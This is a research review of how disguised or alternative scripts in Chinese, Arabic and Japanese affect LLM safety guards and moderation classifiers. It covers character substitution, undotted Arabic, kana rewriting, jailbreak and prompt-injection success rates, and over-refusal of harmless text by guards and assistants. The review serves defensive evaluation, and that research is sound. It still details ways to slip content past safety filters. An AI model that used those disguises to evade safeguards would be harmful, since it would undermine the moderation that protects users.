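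| A mixture | 29 | 1个鸡会 for 一个机会 (a chance) | 0.875 | 0.710 |

Characters replaced by other characters were clearly the hardest for models to catch. The paper describes mixtures as exceptionally difficult to decipher, but every model with results for each type did better on mixtures than on character-for-character replacements. Digits and letters may help by showing that something is unusual, and many letter codes are so common that models have probably learned them as words. Only 13 offensive comments used digits and 18 used mixtures, which is too few to rank these types.

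Overall, no model had an F1 score above 0.672, mainly because they missed so many offensive comments.

| Model and prompt | Offensive comments caught, of 250 | Other comments flagged, of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 109 | 6 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 93 | 6 |
| GPT-4o, with Pinyin | 125 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 131 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning step by step | 101 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, with Pinyin | 145 | 39 |
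| o3-mini | 136 | 19 |
| QwQ-32B | 143 | 34 |

The dataset has no plainly written versions of the comments, so it can't show how many the models would have missed even without the character substitutions. Short insults without context can be hard to judge in any spelling.

Prompting for step-by-step reasoning made all five models tested with it catch fewer harmful comments. One comment literally says that a building is sheltered from the wind, but is an insult when read aloud. GPT-4o analysed the literal meaning, checked for homophones, found none and declared the comment harmless. However, o3-mini and QwQ-32B, which were trained to reason, had the two highest F1 scores.

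### Why Pinyin helped this time

The Pinyin test put a toneless Pinyin version beside each comment. GPT-4o caught 16 more offensive comments and Qwen2.5-32B caught 14 more, with two or three extra false positives each. These results conflict only partly with the earlier study from 2024, in which GPT-4o also improved and only the three small open models got worse. Those three had been fine-tuned, which may have left them less able to use an unfamiliar aid.

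Pinyin can also help more with the RedNote comments than with *ToxiCloakCN*. In the RedNote comments, the substitution often hides the word that makes the comment offensive, and Pinyin can reveal it. In *ToxiCloakCN*, the same swear words appear in both offensive and inoffensive sentences, so recovering them is less useful for telling the two apart. Leaving out tones helps too, because many people use near-homophones that differ from the original word only in tone, and without tones the two match exactly. Other near-homophones still differ slightly, such as *tongxie* used in place of *tongxue* ("classmate").

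The Pinyin prompt left out the ordinary prompt's warning that the text might contain homophones, so a better hint can't explain the gain.

But the evidence is limited to two models and 250 offensive comments. The paper gives only totals, not the number of comments that flipped in each direction, which McNemar's test requires. GPT-4o's improvement would be clearly significant if it caught 16 new comments and lost none it had caught before, but would fall just short of significance if it caught 40 and lost 24. Pinyin also can't help with look-alikes or split characters, because their pronunciation no longer matches the original.

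Training on disguised examples can do more damage. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on just ten examples. Its detection rate for two kinds of substitution rose from under 60% to over 98%, but the share of normal Chinese text that it called toxic rose from 2% to more than 30%. Native speakers who checked its answers found that it still didn't understand the disguised text, so it had apparently just become more likely to label any Chinese text toxic.

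Some test sets could encourage a similar mistake. *ChineseSafe* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark based on Chinese content rules, lists "variant/homophonic words" as a type of illegal content alongside pornography. A guard that learns to flag all such words would treat 我不李姐, a homophonic spelling of "I don't understand", as a violation.

### Split characters and look-alikes from other scripts

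The most detailed study of substitution by shape, *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026), tested 12 models on 980 sentences from three existing datasets, including the RedNote comments. It rewrote characters in two ways. One splits a character into its Chinese components, as in 力口 for 加 ("add"). The other uses similar shapes from elsewhere, as in the Japanese letters カロ for the same character.

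To keep the text readable, the team compiled the replacements by hand and kept only those from which they could still recognise the original character. Two annotators saw 572 replacements without context and named the right character 99.1% of the time, but recognising one replaced character is easier than reading a sentence full of them. The published percentages imply that only about 5% of these replacements used another script, so the check provides much less evidence about that kind. However, annotators preferred that kind to split characters in 148 of 200 comparisons.

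Each model had to label a sentence as hostile towards a group, abusive, benign or dependent on context. The first two labels count as harmful here. The rewriting made models miss a larger share of harmful sentences (up 6.1 percentage points) and wrongly call a larger share of the other sentences harmful (up 4.7 points).

The paper emphasises that models got 24.3% of the decisions wrong that they had got right on the original text. That sounds worse than the five-point fall in accuracy because it leaves out decisions that went from wrong to right. Weighting the published results by label gives an accuracy of about 50% on the originals, so roughly 12 of every 100 decisions went from right to wrong and seven went from wrong to right. Many of these changes probably involve borderline sentences, since even the human annotators agreed only modestly on the labels before discussing them, with a kappa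 of 0.33.

### Whether the decisive words matter most

*SinoGlyphBench* also varies which words it rewrites in each sentence. It rewrites only the words that decide the label (such as an insult and its target), only the other words, or both.

| What changed | Fall in accuracy | Correct decisions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive words | 4.4 points | 77.3% |
| Other words | 2.1 points | 81.6% |
| Both | 8.5 points | 68.3% |

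Replacing characters in the decisive words affects accuracy about twice as much as replacing characters in the other words. The difference hardly changes after adjusting for the number of characters replaced.

Changing both raised the share of missed harmful sentences by 12.5 points, more than the two partial changes combined. Those must add up to about 5.8 points, since the average over the three conditions is 6.1. This is likely because readable words help a model work out the unreadable ones, and a fully disguised sentence has no readable words.

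False positives, by contrast, rose by similar amounts when only the decisive words changed (5.1 points) and when only the other words did (4.8 points). Strange characters seem to make models somewhat more likely to flag harmless text, wherever the characters appear.

Models vary widely in how well they cope. On a smaller set of 157 sentences, with both parts rewritten and no warning in the prompt, they kept these shares of their correct decisions:

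| Model | Split characters | Shapes from other scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 98.1% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 88.2% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.6% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.0% | 66.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.3% | 62.8% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 51.9% | 43.3% |

Gemini's results show that a general model can handle most of this text. Warning the models about disguised characters raised the average score by only 1.0 point for split characters and 1.4 points for shapes from other scripts, though GPT-5.5 gained ten points on those shapes. Showing the sentence as an image helped with shapes from other scripts but made split characters harder.

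### Reading, recovering and judging

Models had to copy the visible text, write out the intended message and then choose a label, which shows where a response first goes wrong. For example, the harmless sentence 我在木又寸下喝茶 ("I'm drinking tea under the tree") splits 树 ("tree") into three components. A model makes a reading error if it miscopies the components, a recovery error if it copies them correctly but interprets them as 村 ("village"), and a judgment error if it recovers the intended sentence but still labels it abusive.

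A program compared the copied and recovered texts with the correct ones, requiring a similarity of 0.85 for reading and 0.70 for recovery. By this standard, 24.8% of responses failed at reading, 12.0% at recovery and 32.8% at judgment, and 30.4% were correct throughout.

But these categories don't reliably identify why a label was wrong. Accuracy on the rewritten text was about 45%, so about 15% of all responses had the right label despite an apparent reading or recovery error. A model that corrects 木又寸 to 树 while copying could fail the reading check because it recognized the intended character. The judgment errors also include disagreements unrelated to the spelling, since models labeled only half of the original sentences correctly.

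The share of each error type also depends on the thresholds. With looser thresholds, reading errors fall to 16.7% and judgment errors rise to 38.9%. With stricter ones, reading errors make up 33.8% and judgment errors 26.5%. Recovery errors stay between 9.6% and 14.6%. Still, the results suggest that decoding the text first, as in Bin Safi's wrapper for Arabizi, would leave many errors, because models' labels often differ from the reference label even when the message has been decoded.

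### Simplified and traditional characters

Mainland China uses simplified characters, and Taiwan and Hong Kong use traditional ones. "Tell me about Hong Kong" is 告诉我关于香港的事 in simplified and 告訴我關於香港的事 in traditional. The words are the same, but three of the nine characters have different code points. This should make the two scripts well suited to a paired test.

Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, compared models' answers to political questions in simplified and traditional Chinese. Every model they examined answered differently in the two scripts by at least some measures, and answers to traditional prompts were more opinionated. They attribute this to training data, since much of the simplified text online comes from places where the state censors it. The prompts asked for information about subjects such as Hong Kong, so the study doesn't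 show whether a guard would miss more harmful requests in one script than in the other.

Scores on ordinary knowledge questions change too. *An Improved Traditional Chinese Evaluation Suite for Foundation Model* (2024) converted an exam from traditional to simplified characters. Multilingual models and models trained mainly on simplified text scored higher on the simplified version, while models trained specifically on traditional text scored higher on the original.

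Yang and colleagues come closer to a safety test because one of their eight kinds of substitution uses traditional characters. That kind was the most readable, scoring 4.5 out of 5. But they converted only the toxic words and left the rest of the sentence in simplified characters. People rarely mix the two scripts like this, so the test resembles disguise more than normal writing in Taiwan.

Guards built for Taiwan are adapted to local content as well as to traditional characters. *TWGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on Taiwanese data raised the share of harmful prompts that a guard caught from 56.4% to 94.0%, on a test set of 665 prompts. The prompts include local vocabulary and politics, so the original guard may have failed because of those rather than the traditional characters. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) presents another guard for risks specific to Taiwan,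 which did worse than a general guard on two English benchmarks (F1 scores of 0.49 against 0.65, and 0.83 against 0.87).

No published test seems to give a guard the same harmful and harmless prompts once entirely in simplified characters and once entirely in traditional ones. Such a test would take little work, but a native reader would need to check the conversion, since some simplified characters correspond to more than one traditional character. Both versions would also need to keep the mainland vocabulary, because switching to Taiwanese terms would reintroduce the problem that makes the TWGuard result hard to interpret.

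## Arabic letters without dots and with added marks

Arabic letters carry two kinds of small signs, dots and vowel marks. Dots are part of a letter and distinguish consonants. In the middle of a word, ب (*b*), ت (*t*) and ن (*n*) have the same shape and differ only in their dots. Vowel marks also show doubled consonants and some grammatical endings. They are optional, whereas leaving out a dot is a spelling mistake.

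| Form | Carpenter | Seas | Sailor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | نجار | بحار | بحار |
| Undotted | ٮحار | ٮحار | ٮحار |
| Fully marked | نَجَّار | بِحَار | بَحَّار |

The dots separate "carpenter" from the other two words, and the vowel marks separate "seas" from "sailor". How often people write the marks depends on the kind of text. *Do Diacritics Matter?* (Inoue, Alhafni and colleagues, 2026) cites a corpus in which 83% of words in children's books have at least one mark, compared with 54% in poetry and 1% in news. Religious texts also use the marks heavily.

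### Readers have context, tokenizers have code points

In a sentence about someone building a table, the undotted word ٮحار can only mean "carpenter". Early Arabic manuscripts had no dots, and people could still read them.

Undotting changes the characters a program receives in two ways. The ج in "carpenter" becomes ح, an ordinary letter with a different sound. The ن becomes ٮ, which has a Unicode code point (U+066E) but isn't part of the modern alphabet. Many classifiers build on BERT, a language model from 2018 whose tokenizer replaces any word it can't assemble from its vocabulary with an "unknown" token. The model then receives the same token for "carpenter" as for any other such word. Byte-based tokenizers have no unknown token, but they split the word into pieces that the model has rarely seen.

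The missing dots seem to matter much less than the unfamiliar characters. Alomari, Ahmad and Al-shaibani (2026), in *Character Iconicity vs. Arbitrariness*, trained models on Arabic reduced to its 19 undotted shapes and found that they performed competitively in tasks such as sentiment analysis and translation. Models still worked even when the team assigned letters to the 19 shapes at random, as long as the assignment stayed the same throughout.

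A large general model may be able to fill in missing dots without such training. The 2025 paper *A Tale of Two Scripts* studies Judeo-Arabic, which is Arabic written in Hebrew letters, some of them dotted. A simple program converted the text to Arabic script, and GPT-4o corrected the output. For words with dotted letters, GPT-4o's accuracy was 93.4% with the dots and 72.1% without them. It fell to 31.5% for words missing the dots on several letters. Only one word in six had dotted letters, so most of the context stayed intact. Undotted Arabic gives a model less context to work from, because many of the surrounding words are missing their dots too.

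### Why people revived undotted writing in May 2021

In May 2021, Arabic-speaking users posted heavily about evictions in Sheikh Jarrah, a neighbourhood of East Jerusalem, and about the fighting in Gaza. Many complained that Facebook and Twitter were removing pro-Palestinian posts or suspending accounts. Al-Monitor's *How Egyptians are using an ancient Arabic script to evade censors* describes how activists, especially in Egypt, began writing without dots. Others put spaces or foreign symbols between the letters of a word.

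The activist Muhammad Hamameh explained the idea in an article he wrote in undotted script for the Egyptian news site Mada Masr. According to Hyperallergic's *People Are Using an Ancient Method of Writing Arabic*, he had first considered Morse code. Websites soon automated the conversion. One of them, Tajawz, disguised Arabic text while keeping it readable to people. Its founders told The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, that the site had nearly a million visits within days of its launch on 17 May.

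The practice continued after that month. For *Lexical algorithmic resistance*, published in the journal *Big Data & Society*, Hosny and Nasef (2025) collected Facebook data to find the most frequent tactics and keywords and where their users lived. They report that such tactics became more common after the war that began in October 2023, and that techniques and keywords vary by region. Their summary for the journal's blog, *What Happens When Your Voice Is Algorithmically Silenced?* (2025), mentions undotted script and words broken into syllables. The study is about what people write and why, so it offers little guidance on how often moderation systems miss the altered posts.

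Some people describe the practice as a way to evade the rules. Israel Hayom (2021) reported that, according to Facebook's internal documents, undotted script had got past Instagram's hate speech filters. If so, the method worked for content that the company had reason to remove.

Other sources describe the tactics as a protest against mistaken removals, and Facebook called some of the removals that May "enforcement errors". Hosny and Nasef call the tactics "resistance" to censorship. Mona Elswah, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, told The National that undotted Arabic was "a language of revolt against platform algorithms". She added that it was harder to read and write and was not a lasting solution. Through interviews, focus groups and surveys, the Center for Democracy and Technology (2024) found that users in North Africa disguised words because they believed platforms were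 censoring them for political reasons.

Both descriptions can be true, since the same converter works on a threat and on a news report. A filter trained to read undotted text will catch more posts that break the rules, but it will also make the same mistakes on undotted posts that it makes on ordinary ones.

### What undotting did to a classifier

Rom and Bar (2021) appear to have been the first to measure the problem, in *Supporting Undotted Arabic with Pre-trained Language Models*. They trained CAMeLBERT, a BERT model for Arabic, on ordinary text for two tasks: labelling tweets as positive, negative or neutral, and finding names of people, places and organisations. They then used a conversion table to remove the dots from the test sentences.

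They tried three remedies, none of which required retraining the classifier:

- removing the dots from every entry in the tokenizer's vocabulary, so that undotted words match
- keeping the original entries and adding undotted versions that point to the same tokens
- restoring the dots with a separate model before the text reaches the classifier

The scores are F1, out of 100.

| Test text and remedy | Sentiment | Names |
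|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 70.55 | 81.39 |
| Undotted, no remedy | 44.86 | 9.16 |
| Undotted, dots removed from vocabulary | 64.50 | 72.85 |
| Undotted, vocabulary extended | 65.03 | 71.68 |
| Undotted, dots restored first | 68.27 | 67.97 |

Removing the dots almost stopped name recognition from working, probably because the model has to identify particular words to find names, while it can still judge a tweet's sentiment from the few words that have no dots.

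Each remedy recovered between 76% and 91% of the loss. The first two change only how the tokenizer looks words up, so most of the loss must have come from unknown tokens. But removing the dots from the vocabulary made 5,852 of the 30,000 entries identical to others, so words like "carpenter" and "seas" can reach the model as the same token. The extended vocabulary avoids this for ordinary text because it keeps the dotted entries.

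Restoring the dots worked best for sentiment and worst for names. Rom and Bar did this with a translation model trained on ten million tweets paired with undotted copies. Such a model sometimes writes the wrong word, which in a safety filter could turn a harmful word into a harmless one, as happened when Bin Safi's models decoded Arabizi.

All three remedies also rely on the conversion table that produced the test sentences. Unicode often has more than one character that could stand for an undotted shape, and text from a website that uses a different one wouldn't match the new vocabulary entries. Rom and Bar didn't test posts that people had undotted themselves, and neither task involved harmful content.

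### Inserted marks, look-alike letters and respellings

Five years later, Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, compared five BERT-type models on tweets labelled positive or negative. Three of their tests change individual characters. The first inserts vowel marks. The second swaps letters that look alike, such as ج, ح and خ, which differ only in their dots. Unlike undotting, this swap uses only letters from the modern alphabet. The third respells words to imitate differences in pronunciation between dialects, for example by writing هو ("he") as هوا.

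| Model | Original text | Marks inserted | Look-alike letters | Sound-based changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 94% | 2% | 0% | 91% |
| CAMeLBERT | 95% | 15% | 17% | 64% |
| mBERT | 87% | 45% | 48% | 65% |
| XLM-T | 94% | 65% | 73% | 80% |
| MARBERT | 99% | 94% | 86% | 97% |

Guessing between two labels would give about 50% accuracy. Confusion alone could hardly produce 0% or 2%, which suggests that the program chose alterations because they flipped the model's answer. Alajmi and colleagues generated the altered sentences separately for each model. The figures are therefore closer to a worst case than to the accuracy expected on a poem with added marks or a sentence with a typing error.

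The tests were probably also small. After the team retrained the models on altered examples, all ten accuracy figures for marks and look-alikes match whole numbers of correct answers out of 115, which suggests that those tests used 115 sentences. If the original tests used the same number, MARBERT's drop from 99% to 94% amounts to about six sentences. AraBERT's accuracy fell far too much to be explained by chance in a small sample.

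Alajmi and colleagues attribute MARBERT's resistance to look-alikes to its training data, which included dialects and messy tweets with mixed scripts. AraBERT was trained mainly on standard Arabic. XLM-T was also trained on tweets and came second on both marks and look-alikes, which supports the idea that training on tweets helps. But the test sentences are tweets too, so MARBERT and XLM-T may have done well simply because the test text resembled their training data.

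Exposure to dialects explains less of the difference between the models. CAMeLBERT also had dialects in its training data, but it did badly on added marks and look-alike characters, and worst of all on sound-based changes, where AraBERT lost only three points.

Another likely cause of the low scores on text with vowel marks is that developers commonly delete the marks before training. Inoue and colleagues cite the AraBERT and CAMeLBERT papers as examples of this practice. A model trained this way has hardly ever seen a marked word, and these two scored lowest when marks appeared. Nobody has separated this effect from that of training on tweets, which would require training the same model on the same text with and without its marks.

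A system can avoid the problem by deleting the marks from incoming text as well. The test sentences had no marks before the program added them, so deletion would have restored the originals exactly. Deleting marks can't repair undotted or look-alike letters, because the information in those letters is missing or wrong.

Retraining on altered examples helped much less. It raised AraBERT's accuracy from 2% to about 23% on text with added marks and from 0% to 21% on look-alikes, but lowered the models' scores on ordinary text by one or two points.

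### Fully marked questions in larger models

Inoue and colleagues tested nine larger language models on multiple-choice questions in three versions: without marks, with whatever marks the original contained, and with nearly every word marked. Of their three question sets, AraTrust is the closest to a safety test because its 522 questions are about trustworthiness. The token counts in the table come from a separate collection of Arabic text.

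| Model | Tokens per word, no marks | Tokens per word, fully marked | AraTrust, original | AraTrust, fully marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4 | 6.3 | 92.5% | 92.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.4 | 7.8 | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| ALLaM 7B | 1.4 | 4.0 | 83.5% | 77.0% |
| Fanar 9B | 2.4 | 6.7 | 85.4% | 78.0% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 2.2 | 7.8 | 85.4% | 76.4% |
| Jais 2 8B | 1.9 | 10.1 | 73.6% | 63.4% |
| AceGPT-v2 8B | 2.6 | 5.8 | 69.2% | 58.8% |
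| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.6 | 5.8 | 83.5% | 62.1% |
| Jais 13B | 1.9 | 9.3 | 79.5% | 56.5% |

Fully marking the questions lowered the average from 81.9% to 72.0%, but it did not affect GPT-4o and barely affected Qwen3. The few marks in the original questions did not change the average.

Inoue and colleagues connect the losses to tokenization, since adding marks to a word splits it into two to five times as many tokens. Tokenization can't be the whole explanation, because Llama lost twice as many points as AceGPT with identical token counts, and Qwen3 lost almost nothing despite using more tokens than either. Some of the loss may also come from wrong marks, because the program that added them gets only about 89% of words right.

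Answering questions about trustworthiness correctly is a different task from refusing harmful requests, but the results suggest that smaller models could misjudge fully marked text. Much of that text is harmless, such as children's stories, poems and scripture.

### Whether anyone has tested guards and assistants

No published study appears to have tested the safety of a current guard model or assistant on undotted or fully marked Arabic. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* calls the effect of vowel marks on refusal "important future work". *SalamahBench* (2026) uses the guard models Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4 to judge Arabic models' responses, but its prompts vary in dialect rather than in their use of dots or marks.

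*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* reports the nearest result, which is for "noisy Arabic". All five assistants it tested refused harmful prompts less often than in clean standard Arabic, by 3 to 16 points, and harmless prompts more often, by 3 to 23 points. The team kept no record of how its program produced the noise, so the result can't be linked to missing dots or added marks.

In *Can AI Decode and Interpret Encrypted Arabic on Facebook and YouTube*, Al-Jarf (2025) tested comprehension by giving Microsoft Copilot and DeepSeek a list of 74 disguised political expressions. Copilot explained 56% of them correctly and DeepSeek 41%. Most of the expressions were nicknames or distorted words, and the list left out the surrounding sentences that readers rely on to understand undotted text.

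The *Jais 3* (2026) team prepared 10,000 examples of ambiguous misspellings for its newer Arabic model, including confusions of letter shapes and dots, but left them out of the final training run because the model no longer showed the weakness. This suggests that a recent model can handle an occasional wrong dot, at least when the task is to give a helpful answer. Undotted posts are harder because most of their words change.

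## Japanese words written in kanji, kana or Latin letters

Japanese writers routinely switch between scripts, usually within one sentence, whereas an Arabic writer who leaves out the dots departs from normal spelling. Kanji are characters of Chinese origin, many of which have several pronunciations. Hiragana and katakana, together called kana, are two sets of signs for the same syllables, and either can spell any Japanese word. People mostly use kanji for the core of nouns and verbs, hiragana for endings and grammatical words, and katakana for foreign loanwords. Here is "apple" in five forms.

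| Script | Written form | Code points |
|---|---|---|
| Kanji | 林檎 | 2 |
| Hiragana | りんご | 3 |
| Katakana | リンゴ | 3 |
| Half-width katakana | ﾘﾝｺﾞ | 4 |
| Latin letters | ringo | 5 |

Each of these forms uses its own code points. Half-width katakana, a narrow version made for early computers, also stores the two small strokes that turn *ko* into *go* as a separate character.

### Script choice is ordinary style

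Karita, Sproat and Ishikawa (2023), in *Lenient Evaluation of Japanese Speech Recognition*, describe spelling variation as a normal part of written Japanese. The word *dame* ("not allowed") appears in hiragana (だめ), katakana (ダメ) and occasionally kanji (駄目). Katakana can add emphasis, much as italics or capitals do in English. Writers may also choose a script for contrast, such as by putting *mechamecha* ("absurdly"), which is normally in katakana, in kanji when other katakana words are nearby.

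In the corpus that Higashiyama and colleagues used to decide which spellings are standard, *omoshiroi* ("interesting") occurred about 7,900 times, 72% of them with kanji (面白い) and 27% in hiragana (おもしろい). *『現代日本語書き言葉均衡コーパス』に見る語表記の量的分布* (山崎, 2023), a study of the same corpus, cites an earlier finding that 29.3% of native Japanese words had more than one spelling, compared with 4.16% of words of Chinese origin. The most variable item was the given name Kōji, with 81 written forms.

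A filter that treated the less common spelling as a sign of evasion would therefore flag more than a quarter of all uses of *omoshiroi*. Very rare spellings are also weak evidence of evasion, since people choose them for looks or tone too. In *生成 AIはWeb小説の文体に影響を及ぼしているのか？*, 三浦 and 久保山 use the choice between kanji and hiragana to measure style in 187 web novels.

### What all-kana text loses

Japanese has no spaces between words, but the change from hiragana to kanji often shows where a new word begins. Text written entirely in hiragana lacks this clue.

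| Sentence | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ここで履物を脱いでください | Please take off your shoes here |
| ここでは着物を脱いでください | Please take off your kimono here |
| ここではきものをぬいでください | Either |

The character は in the last row can be the first syllable of *hakimono* ("footwear") or a topic marker. A moderation system could reasonably treat a request to remove shoes differently from a request to undress, but the hiragana sentence doesn't show which the writer meant. Latin letters remove this ambiguity because people add spaces and spell the topic marker *wa*.

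Other ambiguities remain in Latin letters. *Sanka* can mean "participation" (参加) or "oxidation" (酸化), and *umai* can mean "skilful" (上手い) or "delicious" (美味い).

Software that splits Japanese into words also makes more mistakes when words are written in an unusual script. Higashiyama and colleagues tested MeCab, a popular program for this task, on blog posts and online questions. It correctly separated 98.9% of ordinary words in their standard forms, but only 71.0% of words in a rare script. An extended version designed to also restore standard spellings did so for none of the 248 words in a rare script. Its added rules cover lengthened sounds and similar changes but not a switch of script, so the zero reflects this gap more than the difficulty of the task.

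### Almost no direct evidence

Direct evidence would come from writing the same harmful request in two scripts and finding that an assistant refuses one version and answers the other, or that a guard labels them differently. Apart from *Minionese*, which discusses romanized Japanese only together with other languages, no such comparison for Japanese appears to have been published in English or in Japanese-language conference proceedings.

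In the most closely related study, *Building a Japanese Prompt-Injection Defense Model for LLMs and Its Challenges*, Wada, Sato and Yokoyama trained a classifier to detect prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's instructions. Their data contains 10,000 harmless conversations and about 24,000 attacks, some of which use spelling variants or zero-width spaces.

The classifier was about 99% accurate across all kinds of attack combined. If attacks in pure hiragana made up 1% of the test, the classifier could miss every one and still be 99% accurate. The figure also doesn't show whether the same attack gets the same label in different scripts.

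### What typing errors show

Most people type Japanese on a computer by sound. They enter *sanka* in Latin letters, for example, and a program called an input method editor turns it into さんか and offers kanji such as 参加 and 酸化. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) tested how errors in this process affect language models.

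The experiment used 128 multiple-choice questions from each of three Japanese test sets: JMMLU (academic knowledge), JCommonsenseQA (common sense) and JamC-QA (Japanese culture). A program introduced errors into about 10% of the eligible words or characters in each question but left the answer choices unchanged. Eleven models with 0.5 billion to 20 billion parameters answered every version.

| Error | Example | Average accuracy |
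|---|---|---|
| None | | 60.9% |
| Two keys swapped | *sanak* for *sanka*, which gives 三亜k | 56.2% |
| One wrong key | *nosetu* for *noseru* ("place on"), which gives の節 | 54.2% |
| Wrong homophone | 酸化 (oxidation) for 参加 (participation) | 60.5% |
| English word typed in Japanese mode | みねｃらｆｔ for minecraft | 60.9% |
| Full-width letters and digits | ＡＩ for AI | 61.0% |

Wrong homophones had little effect on average. In one question about game consoles, 現在 ("currently") became 原罪 ("original sin"), which sounds the same, but the question could still be answered correctly because the rest of it was intact.

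The three smallest effects may understate how much these changes affect the models. On the commonsense questions, four of the 11 models scored exactly the same in all three conditions as on the original text. Many of these questions probably contained no Latin letters, digits or words from the study's list of homophones, so the program had nothing to change. Swapped and wrong keys, which can affect almost any Japanese word, lowered accuracy on the same questions by 11 and 12 points.

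The study also doesn't answer the main question about scripts. Its full-width condition changes only Latin letters and digits, and no condition rewrites a kanji word in correct kana. All the questions test knowledge or common sense, so the results don't show whether a model would still refuse a harmful request.

### Whether models connect kanji with kana

*EXECUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2025), a benchmark of how models handle characters, tested open models on converting kanji to hiragana. The models generally understood the task but made mistakes, which Edman and colleagues interpret as a sign of partial knowledge of how kanji sound.

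A moderation system has the opposite task of working out the word from hiragana. Edman and colleagues didn't test that direction because several kanji can share a reading. A model could do well on their task and still misread a request written in hiragana.

Recent commercial models do much better on the readings. *YOMI-Bench* (三林, 高村 and 谷中, 2026) tested ten models on words that use 200 kanji, 100 with a single reading and 100 with several. Five of the results follow.

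| Model | Kanji with one reading | Kanji with several readings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 96.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.6% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o | 96.2% | 69.4% |
| LLM-jp-3-13B | 89.6% | 55.6% |
| Ministral-8B | 46.8% | 30.2% |

LLM-jp-3-13B comes from a Japanese research consortium, so training mainly on Japanese doesn't guarantee accurate readings.

The same model may still link the scripts internally. In *日本語 LLMは内部でどの表記を経由するか*, 石田, 辻村 and colleagues (2026) had models convert katakana words to hiragana. At each layer, they decoded the activations into the tokens the model would produce if processing stopped there. When LLM-jp-3-13B converted ガクシュウ ("learning") to がくしゅう, the kanji form 学習 appeared in the middle layers. Kanji tokens had an average probability of 0.405 across all layers and words in this model, compared with 0.022 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.031 in a version of Llama with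 extra Japanese training.

If a model converts kana to kanji internally, refusals learned from ordinary text might carry over to pure kana. But LLM-jp-3-13B also scored 0.296 on loanwords such as コンピューター ("computer"), which people don't normally write in kanji. Much of the 0.405 may therefore reflect a general tendency to predict kanji. 石田 and colleagues leave the effect on the quality of answers to future work.

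### What Japanese safety tests cover

Japanese safety research has focused on topics and languages. *AnswerCarefully* (Suzuki, Katsumata et al., 2025) presents 1,800 hand-written questions that need careful answers, each with a reference answer. The questions cover topics such as crime, discrimination, privacy and emotional reliance on chatbots. Each response scores from 1 (a major safety violation) to 5 (safe and very helpful), and a safe but useless response scores 3.

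Human raters found large differences between 12 models in use in Japan. Adding 16 copies of the development questions to a Japanese model's training data reduced the share of its responses with safety violations from 44.5% to 15.3%.

The questions are straightforward and undisguised. Suzuki and colleagues describe no versions of the same question in different scripts. A later extension, *AnswerCarefullyデータセットの拡張* by 鈴木, 高橋 and Su Myat Noe, adds regionally sensitive questions and questions that combine text with images.

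*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on a joint exercise by AI safety institutes and other public bodies from eight countries and the European Union. The participants tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. The paper does not identify which results belong to which model. Japanese was among the weakest languages on jailbreak prompts, with only about half of the responses acceptable for at least one model. Japan's team also ran its own tests.

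| Measure | Japanese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Successful prompt injections, Model 1 | 63.7% | 26.3% |
| Successful prompt injections, Model 2 | 33% | 23% |
| Acceptable answers to AnswerCarefully questions, Model 1 | 91.7% | 89.6% |

The advantage for Japanese in the last row is about one question, so the weakness seems to be in handling manipulative instructions, not Japanese questions generally. None of these results compares two ways of writing the same Japanese prompt. One published example mixes scripts, but it does so by adding a Hindi question to a Japanese prompt, which also changes the language.

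Using Japanese can also make a model more cautious. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had models advise a nuclear-armed country on whether to attack a defenceless opponent. In contested scenarios, Claude Sonnet recommended a strike 93% of the time in English and 17% in Japanese. Asking the model to reason in Japanese about an English prompt lowered the rate to 37%. A test of Japanese scripts therefore can't use English requests as its baseline.

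### A test that changes only the script

The 336 test questions in AnswerCarefully would be a good starting point. A harmless request shows the forms that each question would take.

| Form | "Tell me how to peel an apple" |
|---|---|
| Normal spelling | りんごの皮のむき方を教えて |
| Everyday variant | リンゴの皮の剥き方をおしえて |
| Hiragana | りんごのかわのむきかたをおしえて |
| Hiragana with spaces | りんご の かわ の むきかた を おしえて |
| Katakana | リンゴノカワノムキカタヲオシエテ |
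| Half-width katakana | ﾘﾝｺﾞﾉｶﾜﾉﾑｷｶﾀｦｵｼｴﾃ |
| Latin letters | ringo no kawa no mukikata o oshiete |

The everyday variant matters most for ordinary users because it contains only spellings that people regularly choose. Karita and colleagues built a system that generates such variants, and three raters judged more than 95% of the 913 phrases it generated to be valid.

Native speakers would still have to check every conversion. The program Karita and colleagues used to find word readings was about 97% accurate per word. If errors are independent, a 20-word sentence has a 46% chance of containing at least one. The checkers should also read each kana version without seeing the original, and exclude questions that have become ambiguous. In the hiragana example, *kawa* could mean "skin" or "river", but the mention of peeling shows that it means "skin".

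The test also needs harmless questions that sound risky, written in the same seven forms. *大規模言語モデルのための日本語安全性境界テスト*, by 黒澤, 高山 and colleagues, presents a Japanese test of excessive refusal that could supply these questions. Besides assistants, the test could include a guard trained for Japanese, such as the open-source guard from *ARISE Japanese Guardrail*, by 澁谷 and 奥井.

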